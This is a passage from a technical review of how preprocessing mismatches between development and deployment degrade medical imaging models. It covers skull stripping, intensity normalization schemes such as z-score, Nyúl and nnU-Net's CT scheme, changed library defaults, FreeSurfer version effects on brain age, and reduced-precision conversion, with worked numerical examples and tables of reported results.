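BET replaced MASS at test time, but the paper's main text gives errors in years only for BET. In people with normal cognition, these were 5.9 years on ADNI, 4.6 on an Argentine dataset, 6.0 on a Canadian one and 8.4 on a Polish one. Without results for MASS, nobody can calculate how much error the replacement added.

The other two models that analyse the scan directly offer a rough comparison, since the researchers could follow their recommended preprocessing. The last column gives equal weight to the four datasets:

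| Model | Stripping tool | Error reported by its developers | Error in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBrainNet | BET instead of MASS | 4.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Pyment | FreeSurfer, as recommended | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| BrainAgeNeXt | SynthStrip, as recommended | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |

DeepBrainNet's error rose the most, by 2.1 years, but this increase does not measure the effect of the stripping mismatch. A harmful change of mask would increase the error, but new scanners and different age groups can do so even without a change in stripping. BrainAgeNeXt's error rose by 0.9 years with the correct tool. DeepBrainNet also overestimated the ages of young adults and underestimated those of older people, a pattern the study found to some degree in every model.

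SynthStrip drew more accurate masks in the Hannover study, but BET worked better with DeepBrainNet. These results do not conflict, because the scans and age groups differed. BET may have worked better because its outlines are closer to those of MASS, though the researchers did not test this. For an existing model, similarity to the training masks may matter more than anatomical accuracy, so a hospital should not assume that a newer stripping tool will improve the results.

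Skull-stripping tools are unusually easy to compare for a brain-age model, because the hospital already knows each patient's age. To find out which tool leads to the fewest errors in a tumour-detection model, the hospital would need scans with confirmed diagnoses.

### Foundation models pretrained on stripped scans

A foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on a large dataset so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Its encoder turns a scan into a list of numbers called features, from which a much smaller classifier can learn a task. Luu and Tuchinov tested two brain MRI encoders, BrainIAC and BrainFM, both pretrained on stripped scans aligned to a template. Luu and Tuchinov did no additional stripping or alignment on the test scans, and 10 of the 17 datasets contained whole-head scans.

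The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier to recognise the type of MRI scan, such as T1-weighted or T2-weighted. They trained it on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. On unseen datasets, BrainIAC and BrainFM did no better than an untrained network. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were pretrained on scans of many parts of the body, did better.

A skull-stripping mismatch is an obvious possible cause of the poor results, and Luu and Tuchinov acknowledge this and include a control experiment to test it. Their own explanation is that most encoders represent the same difference, such as that between T1 and T2, differently in each dataset. They attribute the success of 3DINO and SAM-Med3D to broader pretraining.

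Within each dataset, features from every encoder were enough to recognise the type of scan, so the presence of the skull and scalp did not erase this information from BrainIAC's or BrainFM's features. But the type of scan is easy to recognise because it affects the brightness of the whole image. The same mismatch might erase information about a small tumour or slight shrinkage of the hippocampus.

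Training let the classifier adapt to the fixed encoder's altered output, as it did with MedGemma's language part. A hospital that installs a finished product keeps both the encoder and the classifier fixed, so a stripping mismatch could do more harm there than in this experiment.

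## Intensity normalization

After skull stripping and resampling, the values in an MRI scan still have no fixed unit, so the same tissue might measure 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. Normalization rescales the values so that similar tissues get similar numbers. Pipelines also normalize CT scans and X-rays, because networks train more reliably on small numbers near 0.

Every normalization method needs statistics, such as a mean or a maximum. Some pipelines calculate them from each image, while others calculate them once from the training set and apply them to every later image. Two pipelines can therefore use the same formula and still produce different arrays from the same image.

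### Formulas and their statistics

In this table, x is a voxel's old value and y its new one:

| Method | Formula | Statistics | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | y = (x − min) / (max − min) | Lowest and highest values | The image |
| Percentile | Clip x to the range p₁ to p₉₉, then y = (x − p₁) / (p₉₉ − p₁) | 1st and 99th percentiles | The image |
| Z-score | y = (x − μ) / σ | Mean μ and standard deviation σ | The image, part of it, or the training set |
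| Nyúl | y = sₖ + (x − pₖ) × (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ) / (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ) | Percentiles pₖ and their target values sₖ | The image for pₖ, the training set for sₖ |
| Histogram equalization | y = 255 × the share of pixels with values up to x | The whole histogram | The image |

*A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation* (Mills, Conaghan and Relton, 2026) describes the Nyúl method. The method builds a template of target intensities from the training images. It then moves each chosen percentile of a new image to its target and shifts the values in between proportionally. A hospital needs the developers' template, because one built from local scans would have different targets.

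Histogram equalization makes all grey levels about equally common. Adaptive versions do this separately in small regions of the image, and a variant called CLAHE limits how much it amplifies noise. The hospital has to copy the region size and the limit used in development.

MRI scans often need bias field correction before intensity scaling. A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across the scan caused by the equipment, not the tissue. In a simple model, measured value = true value × field. If white matter should measure 100 and grey matter 80, and the field falls from 1.2 on one side of the head to 0.8 on the other, grey matter on the bright side measures 96 and white matter on the dark side measures 80. Min-max and z-score scaling apply the same formula to every voxel, so they cannot make the white matter brighter than the grey matter again.

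N4ITK, a well-known correction method, estimates the bias field from the image itself. *A Generalized Network for MRI Intensity Normalization* (Simkó, Löfstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes the established methods as slow and hard to tune for a given dataset, and presents a neural network that was more accurate than N4ITK and almost 70 times as fast. According to the paper, the correction matters little for visual diagnosis, so a radiologist may not notice if a hospital's pipeline leaves it out.

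The word "normalization" is ambiguous. Simkó and colleagues use it for bias-field correction, whereas *A deep learning model integrating FCNNs and CRFs for brain tumor segmentation* (2017) corrected the field with N4ITK and then normalized each scan by subtracting its mode, the most common value. An engineer who knows only that the developers "normalized" the scans cannot tell which operations to reproduce.

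### Which voxels the z-score uses

Take a skull-stripped MRI scan in which the brain fills 40% of the voxels and has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100. The background is 0. For the whole volume:

- The mean is 0.4 × 600 = 240.
- The mean of the squared values is 0.4 × (600² + 100²) = 148,000.
- The standard deviation is √(148,000 − 240²) ≈ 301.

The average intensity of brain tissue becomes (600 − 240) / 301 ≈ 1.2 after normalization, or 0 if the software calculates the mean and standard deviation from the brain alone.

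| Statistics | Brain (mean ± standard deviation) | Dark lesion at 400 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole volume | 1.20 ± 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.80 |
| Brain only, applied to every voxel | 0 ± 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Brain only, with the background left at 0 | 0 ± 1 | −2 | 0 |

A network trained on scans normalized with brain-only statistics might learn to flag tissue below −1.5 as a dark lesion. If the deployment pipeline used whole-volume statistics instead, no voxel in the scan would fall below −0.80, so the network would flag nothing.

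This mismatch is easy to introduce by accident. According to TorchIO's *Preprocessing* documentation, its normalization functions use every voxel in the image unless the programmer specifies a mask.

Whole-volume statistics also depend on how much empty space surrounds the head. If the hospital crops the same scan so that the brain fills 60% of it, the normalized intensity of average brain tissue falls from 1.20 to 0.79. Padding the scan before normalization raises it.

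Many networks process large scans in smaller patches. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) points out that a network trained on separately normalized patches receives a different intensity distribution if the software normalizes the whole image at test time. In the example above, a patch entirely inside the brain has a mean of 600, so average brain tissue becomes 0, but in a patch that is half background, the same tissue becomes 0.97. The head and neck pipeline avoids the mismatch by normalizing each patch as the network reaches it.

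### nnU-Net's two schemes

*Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes how nnU-Net normalizes images. By default, it z-scores each non-CT image with that image's own mean and standard deviation. If cropping away the empty borders shrinks the scans by an average of 25% or more, as it often does for skull-stripped brains, nnU-Net normalizes only the non-zero voxels. The background then stays at 0, which is also the value of average brain tissue after normalization, as in the last row of the table above.

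For CT, nnU-Net gathers all the voxels in the training set that belong to a labelled structure and stores their 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles, mean and standard deviation. It clips every scan to the two percentiles, subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored standard deviation. According to its paper, nnU-Net uses this fixed scale to preserve the information CT values carry about physical properties of tissue.

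The scheme works only if the input is in HU. Suppose the stored percentiles are −50 and 250 HU, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 50. Liver at 100 HU is normalized to 0 and a tumour at 60 HU to −0.8. If the hospital's software fails to apply an intercept of −1024, the same tissues enter as 1124 and 1084. Both are clipped to 250 and normalized to 3, which removes the contrast between the tumour and the liver.

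Hospitals sometimes run nnU-Net models in other software, which has to reproduce these steps. Moltz, in *PreprocessForNNUNetInference*, documents a module that does this in MeVisLab, an image processing platform. The settings have to match the plans file that nnU-Net wrote during training. Three details could cause a mismatch:

- The default scheme is the one for images other than CT.
- The option to use only non-zero voxels is off by default, so a model trained on skull-stripped brains could receive whole-volume statistics.
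- The module resamples with a Lanczos filter, while nnU-Net uses a cubic spline by default.

Another reimplementation, shown in the source code page *nnunet raw*, handles the CT scheme and appears to raise an error for the others. This is less convenient but safer, because the engineer learns immediately that a scheme is unsupported.

One word in a settings file can determine whether nnU-Net normalizes a channel with its CT scheme or with a z-score. Zhack (2024), in *Mistake in the dataset.json*, noticed that a competition's file labelled both the CT and the PET channel "CT", so nnU-Net applied its CT scheme to PET. Zhack changed the PET label to "PT" to get the z-score. Another forum member, jdex, replied that the "CT" label was deliberate because PET uptake values, like CT values, are meant to be a standardized physical quantity. Either scheme can work, but a model trained with one needs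 the same one in deployment.

### Implants, labels and black boxes

A few extreme values can shift every other value in a min-max scaled image. On a CT scan that runs from −1000 to 1500 HU, min-max scaling maps liver at 100 HU to 0.440 and a tumour at 40 HU to 0.416. If the patient has a titanium implant that measures 15,000 HU, the same tissues map to 0.069 and 0.065, and the contrast between them falls from 0.024 to 0.004.

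Text can do the same to an X-ray. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, explain that some machines write notes such as the patient's position directly into the pixels. Nobody can recover the original image afterwards. To protect patients' privacy, the team's software covered names and dates with black boxes. Research images may therefore have black boxes where a hospital's own images have bright text:

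| X-ray | Lowest value | Highest value | Tissue at 1500 after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 300 | 3000 | 0.44 |
| Bright label | 300 | 4095 | 0.32 |
| Black box over the label | 0 | 3000 | 0.50 |

The values are invented, and the black box makes no difference in an image whose background is already 0.

Percentile scaling is largely unaffected by a label or implant that covers less than 1% of the image. A large joint replacement can cover more than that, and the 99th percentile is then the intensity of a metal pixel.

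### The order of steps

Clipping removes the influence of extreme values only if it happens before the software calculates the normalization statistics. Suppose 99% of an image is tissue with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100, and 1% is metal at 10,000. The pipeline clips values above 1000 and applies a z-score.

| Order | Mean | Standard deviation | Tissue after the z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
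| Clip, then calculate statistics | 604 | 107 | −0.04 ± 0.93 |
| Calculate statistics, then clip | 694 | 941 | −0.10 ± 0.11 |

Both orders remove the bright metal from the final image, but the second leaves the tissue with about one-ninth of its contrast. On an image without metal, the two orders give almost the same result, so testing on a few ordinary scans would not reveal the difference.

BiaPy, a Python library for biomedical images, offers optional percentile clipping before normalization. Another option divides the image by either 255 or 65,535, depending on the image's maximum value. A 12-bit X-ray with a maximum of 4095 would have a maximum of 0.06 after this division, while an 8-bit copy of it would have a maximum of 1.

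*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) clipped outliers before the z-score in its main chest X-ray dataset but not in the others, and did not measure the effect of this difference. It gives the clipping limits as the mean plus or minus three times the variance, but "variance" should probably be "standard deviation". An X-ray with a standard deviation of 500 has a variance of 250,000, so the printed limits would clip nothing.

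Stored statistics also apply only to images that have been through the same earlier preprocessing steps. *MoRE* (2024), a model trained on X-rays, electrocardiograms and reports, applied adaptive histogram equalization to its X-rays before calculating the training set's mean and standard deviation. If a hospital skipped the equalization but normalized with the same two numbers, its images would not be centred on the same value as the training images.

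### Chest X-ray collections with built-in processing

MIMIC-CXR-JPG is the JPEG version of MIMIC, the chest X-ray collection used for WindowNet, and its images have already been through several of these steps. Johnson and colleagues scaled each image from its minimum to its maximum, inverted it if the header required it, equalized its histogram, and saved it as a JPEG at quality 95. The original DICOM files are also public, but *ISLE* (2023) reports that they take up 4.6 TB, compared with 558 GB for the JPEG version.

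A hospital's X-rays arrive without this equalization. In an image whose values range from 0 to 4095, a lung pixel might have a stored value of 600, with 40% of the pixels no brighter. Min-max scaling alone turns that value into 37 on the 8-bit scale, while equalization turns it into 102. A network trained on the JPEG version would therefore receive images with much darker lungs from a hospital whose software only rescales them.

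The paper's description of the inversion step is unreliable because it says that air should appear white and the area outside the body black, although that area is also air. Engineers can follow the team's published code instead.

CheXpert, another large public collection, also consists of JPEG images scaled to 0–255. A developer who combines public collections may therefore train on images processed in several ways. To handle this, *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) applied the MIMIC preprocessing to all five of its chest X-ray collections, including MIMIC-CXR-JPG. Equalizing an image twice does little harm, because the grey levels are already about equally common after the first pass, so equalizing every image is safer than guessing which ones have already been equalized.

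### The number range a model expects

Chest X-ray models also differ in the range of pixel values they require. *TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes a library of such models whose inputs must be scaled to a range of −1024 to 1024. The paper calls the origin of this range arbitrary, though it resembles Hounsfield units. For models first trained on everyday photographs, developers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, then standardize them using the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, prepared chest X-rays this way after scaling each image by its own minimum and maximum.

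| Convention | Black (0) | Mid-grey (128) | White (255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ImageNet statistics, red channel | −2.12 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| TorchXRayVision | −1024 | 4 | 1024 |

If a program sends a TorchXRayVision model an X-ray with pixel values between 0 and 1, those values span less than a thousandth of the range the model expects, and the image looks uniformly mid-grey.

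TorchXRayVision scales pixel values using the range the file format allows rather than each image's own minimum and maximum. According to the paper, scaling each image to its own range would arbitrarily increase the contrast and could remove information. The programmer therefore has to know the true bit depth. If a 12-bit X-ray is stored in a 16-bit file and the program divides by the 16-bit maximum, the brightest pixel becomes −896 instead of 1024, and the image is almost black.

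Scaling images to a common range does not make their intensities comparable. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) scaled seven X-ray collections to between −1024 and 1024 to make their bit depth uniform. An equalized image and an ordinary one can both fill that range and still have very different values for lung tissue.

### What studies have measured

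Most experiments on normalization retrain the network for each method. Mills and colleagues used seven kinds of normalization, training a separate nnU-Net with each to outline the menisci, the cartilage pads in the knee. They tested each network on scans from the collection used for training and on scans of 155 patients at Stanford, which came from a different imaging protocol. Their peak-based method locates one peak in the intensity histogram and uses it to set the scale. The idea comes from brain MRI, where the peak corresponds to healthy white matter.

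| Method | Dice score, same collection | Dice score, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 0.890 | 0.790 |
| Min-max | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| Percentile | 0.889 | 0.785 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.887 | 0.783 |
| CLAHE | 0.888 | 0.789 |
| Nyúl | 0.889 | 0.791 |
| Peak-based | 0.891 | 0.784 |

Every network scored about 0.10 lower on the Stanford data, where the best and worst normalization methods differed by less than 0.01. The choice of normalization explained only 0.5% of the variation in the Stanford scores. Still, the z-score networks underestimated meniscus volume by about 2%, while the Nyúl networks had almost no such bias.

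These are matched comparisons, so they do not show that a hospital can swap one method for another. The design of nnU-Net does offer some protection, however, because each convolution is followed by instance normalization, which subtracts the mean of that layer's output and divides by its standard deviation. If the input changes from x to ax + b, with a above 0, the convolution's output also changes by a constant factor and a constant offset, and instance normalization removes both. Min-max and z-score versions of a scan differ in this way, so the first layer's normalized output should be nearly identical for both, except near the edges of a patch, although Mills and colleagues did not test this.

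The protection does not cover clipping, equalization or the Nyúl method, which change some values more than others. Many classifiers, such as the ResNet-18 in Buturović's study, also lack it because they use batch normalization, which normally applies averages stored during training.

Two X-ray studies described earlier provide the closest evidence on the effect of a test-time change, and their results differ. A different conversion to 8 bits hardly affected the scaphoid fracture network, while changes in brightness and contrast significantly increased the bone-age network's errors. Neither study swapped one normalization formula for another, so the size of the performance loss in MRI segmentation, MRI classification or chest X-ray diagnosis remains uncertain.

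### Site differences and large lesions

Developers often hope that normalization will make scans from different hospitals interchangeable. *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022) gives some support for this. Its two lung nodule collections were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast, and histogram equalization removed that difference. After equalization, a network trained on both could not use overall brightness to recognise an image's source.

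A normalization method designed for one type of scan may help more than a general one. Ghazvanchahi and Maralani (2023), in *Effect of Intensity Standardization on Deep Learning for WML Segmentation*, trained networks to outline white matter lesions on 60 brain scans from one study and tested them on 128 from three others. All were FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that makes these lesions bright. IAMLAB, a method designed for FLAIR, gave better results than the z-score, Nyúl or white matter peak methods, or no normalization.

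On the knee images, the Nyúl method aligned the intensities of the two collections more closely than the z-score did, but segmentation was not significantly better. Mills and colleagues suggest that matching histograms may remove real biological differences.

Histogram equalization can change the pixel values of healthy tissue when disease appears elsewhere in the image. Suppose the lungs make up the darkest 40% of a normal chest X-ray, excluding the background. Typical lung tissue then gets a value of 0.2 × 255 = 51. If fluid turns one lung white, the other lung makes up the darkest 20%, and its typical value falls to 26 although nothing in it has changed. The average brightness of an equalized image is always close to 128, so a network cannot use the overall whitening as a sign of disease.

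Large lesions cause a similar problem on MRI. In the next table, healthy brain has a mean intensity of 600 and a standard deviation of 100, as before, and a bright lesion measures 1200. The simplified Nyúl template maps the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a healthy brain to 20, 50 and 80 and extends the last line segment beyond 80.

| Share of the brain that the lesion fills | Lesion after a brain-only z-score | Lesion after Nyúl scaling |
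|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 | 186 |
| 15% | 2.2 | 80 |

The larger lesion raises the mean, the standard deviation and the 90th percentile, so it looks less abnormal than the small one. With Nyúl scaling, the larger lesion gets the value the template assigns to bright healthy tissue. Training with the same normalization does not prevent this, though a network that has learned from many large lesions may handle them better. On CT, nnU-Net's stored statistics avoid the problem, because a haemorrhage at 65 HU gets the same value whether it fills 1% of the brain or 15%.

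## Software versions and library defaults

Two engineers can use the same window, voxel spacing and normalization formula and still produce different arrays, because libraries often implement the same named operation differently. Updating a library can also change the output of a pipeline whose own code has not changed.

### One operation, several results

Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, point out that the JPEG standard does not require every decoder to produce identical pixels. Decoding includes reversing a cosine transform, which takes many multiplications, and some decoders approximate them to save time. When the paper appeared, the deep learning framework TensorFlow defaulted to a fast method on some systems and an accurate one on others. The same script could therefore read different pixel values from the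 same JPEG file on two computers, a problem that lossless files avoid.

Image libraries can also decode the same colour JPEG to slightly different pixel values. These files usually store each pixel as a brightness Y and two colour values, Cb and Cr, which the decoder converts to red, green and blue. The Python image library Pillow calculates red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), while OpenCV uses a factor of 1.403. For a pixel with Y = 100 and Cr = 164, the results are 150.47 and 150.51, which round to 150 and 151. The choice of factor hardly affects a greyscale X-ray saved as a colour JPEG, because its Cr is about 128 everywhere.

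Rounding conventions also vary. If resizing produces 127.9 and the program needs a whole number, rounding gives 128, but cutting off the decimals gives 127. Cutting off the decimals darkens pixels by about half a grey level on average.

Engineers often choose a library for its speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) timed 12 decoders, and *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) timed eight complete ways of loading images. One of the eight used a version of Pillow with a fast mode that can change the precision of its arithmetic. A speed test does not show whether the fastest option produces pixel values consistent with those the network was trained on.

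### Early measurements on photographs

Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, kept six trained networks fixed and changed one preprocessing step at a time on the ImageNet photographs. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct:

| Change at test time | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Red and blue channels swapped | 11.0 to 14.2 |
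| Central crop left out | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Different number-type conversion | No more than 0.02 |

Even with red and blue swapped, the networks classified 59% to 67% of the photographs correctly. A developer who tried a few images could easily conclude that the pipeline worked.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, a test set of the same photographs decoded and resized by different libraries. Switching between the Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decoders changed the accuracy of 13 networks by no more than 0.04 points. Resizing had a larger effect, and a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored between 76.7% and 78.0% with six resize methods from Pillow and OpenCV.

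### The SysNoise benchmark

*SysNoise* (2023) extended this work to more than 20 networks and to object detection, segmentation and text. The team trained each network with one setup and then changed the software only at testing, so the benchmark measures mismatches. It covers three stages:

- **Preprocessing:** four JPEG decoders, 11 resize methods, and a colour conversion through YUV, a format that many hardware decoders use.
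- **The network's own calculations:** numerical precision, the method for enlarging feature maps, and the rounding of their size. For example, when a pooling layer halves a map 112 pixels wide, it produces a map 56 or 57 pixels wide, depending on the rounding rule.
- **Postprocessing:** the calculation of box sizes in object detection. A box from pixel 10 to pixel 19 is 9 pixels wide by subtraction, but 10 if the software counts both end pixels.

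The table shows the loss for three networks. Each column uses the usual measure for its task, on a scale of 0 to 100: top-1 accuracy for classification, average precision for detection, and intersection over union (a measure of overlap) for segmentation. A dash means the benchmark has no result for that combination.

| Change at test time | ResNet-50, classification | Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, detection | U-Net, segmentation |
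|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 76.39 | 37.36 | 61.98 |
| JPEG decoder (average) | −0.98 | −0.02 | −0.003 |
| Resize method (average) | −0.75 | −1.12 | −0.04 |
| Resize method (worst) | −1.69 | −3.15 | −0.06 |
| Colour conversion | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 8-bit precision | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Rounding of map size | −1.24 | −3.14 | – |
| Enlargement method | – | −1.66 | −2.74 |
| Box calculation | – | −2.39 | – |
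| All combined | −3.95 | −10.67 | −2.85 |

Preprocessing differences hardly affected the U-Net. Its largest single loss of accuracy came from a change to the upsampling method inside the network. A hospital could therefore give the network exactly the same input as the developers did and still lose accuracy by running it in different software.

Small changes can also reinforce one another. Switching ResNet-50 to 8-bit precision lowered performance by 0.06 points when it was the only change, but by 1.09 points when it was added to several others. Testing each change separately would have missed most of that loss.

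Performance generally dropped less in larger networks than in smaller ones of the same design. The largest drop in classification was in MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, which lost 9.31 points with the least suitable resize method and 9.97 with all the changes combined.

The decoder results are harder to interpret because it is unclear which library the networks were trained with. Wang and colleagues name Pillow, but four of their classification networks have the same accuracies as networks in ImageNet-S, where decoding with NVIDIA's DALI library gave accuracies 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than the other decoders. The matching figures suggest that at least these four were trained with DALI. If so, a hospital that followed the published description and used Pillow would have created a mismatch between training and deployment.

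FFmpeg also gave inconsistent results. It matched Pillow almost perfectly in ImageNet-S, but in a separate *SysNoise* experiment, switching from Pillow to FFmpeg lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 75.3%. The version or settings may have differed, so knowing which library was used is not enough to know how it processed an image.

### Bilinear resizing in Pillow and OpenCV

*SysNoise* also trained ResNet-50 networks with different resize methods and tested each network with all of them. The results, in percent accuracy, allow a direct comparison of matched and mismatched pipelines:

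| Training method | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Random mix of methods | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 |

Pillow and OpenCV both call their resizing method bilinear, but only Pillow applies anti-aliasing when it shrinks an image. When training and testing used the same library, scores for the two methods differed by only 0.1 points. Testing the Pillow-trained network on images resized with OpenCV lowered its score by 1.2 points.

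The gap was wider for nearest-neighbour resizing. A network trained and tested with it scored 0.6 points lower than one trained and tested with Pillow's bilinear method, whereas the Pillow-trained network lost 4.4 points when it was switched to nearest-neighbour only at test time.

Training with a random mix of methods made the network less sensitive to the choice of method, with little loss of accuracy. Another remedy, TENT, which adjusts a network to new images while it is in use, raised the average loss caused by changing decoders from 0.98 to 4.81 points for a ResNet-50.

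These experiments all used everyday photographs rather than medical images. Such photographs contain large objects and plenty of colour, so the figures cannot be used to predict the drop in performance on a chest X-ray or a mammogram. The closest medical evidence is the study described earlier, in which Tixier and colleagues compared two programs for the same resampling step.

### Defaults that changed between versions

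Three widely used Python libraries have changed a default in a way that alters the network's input:

| Library and version | Earlier default | New default | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-image 0.15 | `resize` shrinks images without anti-aliasing | It blurs them first | Smoother small images and fainter thin lines |
| torchvision 0.17 | `Resize` applies anti-aliasing to Pillow images but not to tensors, PyTorch's arrays | It applies anti-aliasing to both in bilinear and bicubic modes | The same effect, but only in pipelines that resize tensors |
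| pydicom 3.0 | `pixel_array` returns YCbCr values for colour images stored in that form | It converts them to RGB | False colours if older code converts them again |

In each case the new default is the more sensible choice for a new project, but a network trained with the old behaviour still needs it. In the earlier mammogram example, adding anti-aliasing made a network trained without it perform worse.

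The pydicom change affects colour images such as ultrasound, endoscopy and pathology slides. Suppose a pixel of reddish tissue has the RGB values (200, 120, 110). If older code treats these as YCbCr and converts them again, the pixel becomes (175, 216, 186), a pale green. If a program relies on the new default but the hospital has installed an older version, the network receives the unconverted values (143, 110, 169), which look purple when displayed as RGB. CT scans and ordinary X-rays are greyscale, so testing on them would reveal neither fault.

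Changes to library defaults can reach a hospital without anyone editing the pipeline. If the setup script installs the latest version of a library, a new default takes effect the next time somebody rebuilds the server.

### FreeSurfer versions and brain age

Some models receive measurements instead of images, so the program that makes the measurements is part of the preprocessing. FreeSurfer, a widely used research program, measures the volume, surface area and thickness of brain structures on MRI. Gronenschild and colleagues showed in 2012 that its results varied with the FreeSurfer version, workstation type and operating system version.

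Biondo, Bennallick and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-age in ultra-low-field MRI*, examined what a version change does to a model's output. They used existing scans of 23 healthy adults from an ordinary 3-tesla MRI machine and two portable scanners with a far weaker magnetic field. FreeSurfer 7.4 and a beta release of version 8.0 then measured the same T1-weighted scans, and a fixed model called PyBrainAge estimated each person's age from the measurements. The table gives the average error in years:

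| Scanner | FreeSurfer command | Version 7.4 | Version 8.0 beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-tesla | `recon-all` | 7.05 | 9.79 |
| First portable | `recon-all` | 12.40 | 10.11 |
| Second portable | `recon-all` | 13.20 | 9.47 |
| 3-tesla | `recon-all-clinical` | 9.40 | 9.47 |
| First portable | `recon-all-clinical` | 7.99 | 8.25 |
| Second portable | `recon-all-clinical` | 9.12 | 9.43 |

With the standard `recon-all` command, the newer version reduced the error on the portable scanners but increased it by 2.7 years on the 3-tesla machine. PyBrainAge is designed for measurements like those from version 7, so the upgrade created a mismatch for ordinary scans. On the portable scanners, better handling of poor images may have outweighed this mismatch.

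On the 3-tesla scans, the correlation between estimated and real age fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. R², which also penalizes estimates that are too high or too low overall, fell from 0.65 to 0.36. Much of the extra error was therefore probably a systematic shift, which does not affect correlation.

Upgrading had little effect with `recon-all-clinical`, a command designed for ordinary hospital scans. Switching between the two commands mattered more. For example, both commands produce a region called "CSF", but it covers different anatomy in each. The team had to estimate the CSF value and four others with a small additional model before PyBrainAge could use the output of `recon-all-clinical`.

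The size of these effects is uncertain because the study had only 23 participants and no formal statistical comparison. One scan from each portable scanner failed the quality check with `recon-all` in version 8.0, so the groups were not quite identical. Still, both versions processed scans from the same people, so differences between people cannot explain most of the change.

### An outdated script in SynthRAD2025

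A team's own scripts can also be out of date. SynthRAD2025 was a competition to generate CT images from MRI or from cone-beam CT, a type of scan used in radiotherapy. In May 2025, one of the organizers announced in *Revised CT/CBCT for Task 1 & Task 2* (mmaspero, 2025) that the team had mistakenly used an outdated script for part of the data preparation. Some CT volumes were clipped inconsistently or not at all, so they still contained unusually high values from the original hospital scans.

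The organizers clipped all CT volumes to the range −1024 to 3071 HU, clipped the cone-beam scans again, and reissued the data. The MRI scans did not change.

Under min-max scaling, unclipped metal would reduce the contrast of all other tissue, as in the earlier implant example. The fault could also distort the scoring. If metal measured 15,000 HU and a network generated 3071 HU for it, its error would be 0 against the clipped scan and 11,929 HU against the unclipped one. Metal in 0.1% of the voxels would add about 12 HU to the average error. The announcement does not report how much the fault affected any competitor's model.

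This repair was safer than the one for CT-RATE because clipping a scan twice gives the same result as clipping it once. The organizers published the corrected script but still advised participants to download everything again. Data from one hospital came in a separate download, so a participant who replaced only the main files would have trained on a mix of old and new versions.

### Reduced numerical precision

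Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). To make a network faster or smaller, an engineer may convert it to 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8). This conversion can cause the same kind of silent failure as a preprocessing mismatch, although it changes the model rather than its input. *AIPC* (2026), which describes software for automating such conversions, warns that a network can convert successfully and still calculate something different from the original.

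Numerical precision can also affect preprocessing. FP16 represents every whole number up to 2,048, but only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, and nothing above 65,504. If a program converts a 12-bit X-ray's stored values to FP16 before scaling them, the brighter half of the range loses every second grey level. Scaling the values to between 0 and 1 first avoids most of this loss.

To convert a network to INT8, the software finds the range of values inside it by running some sample images. *Post-Training Quantization for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the step size for a range from x_min to x_max as s = (x_max − x_min) / 255. If the sample values run from −2 to 6, the step is 0.031. A value of 1 then becomes 1.004, but a value of 9 is outside the range, so the software clips it to about 6. If the sample images were preprocessed differently from the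 hospital's images, the range may be wrong and the software may clip important values.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured how often converting a network changes its decisions. He prepared 7,854 photographs once and gave the same arrays to each version of four image classifiers, so preprocessing could not contribute to the differences. He also tested a text model. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed a single decision, although some outputs differed in their last digits.

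By default, the converter TensorRT allows TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits during multiplication than strict 32-bit arithmetic. This changed up to 9 of the 7,854 decisions, while FP16 changed up to 26. An engineer who asks for a 32-bit network and accepts the default settings may therefore get one that computes slightly differently. Such a setting might also explain some of the disagreements that *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* found between frameworks and graphics processors, though neither study tested this.

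Conversion to INT8 changed far more decisions. One conversion of a ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points but changed the decision on 4.07% of the photographs, or about 320. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Repeating the conversion with different sample images produced a network that disagreed with the first on 3.44% of the photographs.

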